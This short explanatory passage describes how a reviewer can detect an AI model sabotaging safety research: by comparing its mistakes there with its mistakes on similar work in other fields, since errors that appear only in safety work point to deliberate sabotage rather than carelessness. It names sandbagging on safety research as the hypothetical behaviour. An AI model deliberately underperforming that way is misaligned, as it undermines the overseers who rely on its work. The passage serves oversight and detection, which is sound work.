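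A reviewer who suspects sabotage can compare the model's mistakes in safety research with its mistakes in similar work on other subjects. If the model underrates new methods equally often in both, carelessness is the more likely explanation. If it does so only in safety research, that is evidence of sabotage, and the reviewer could not have found this pattern in a single transcript.
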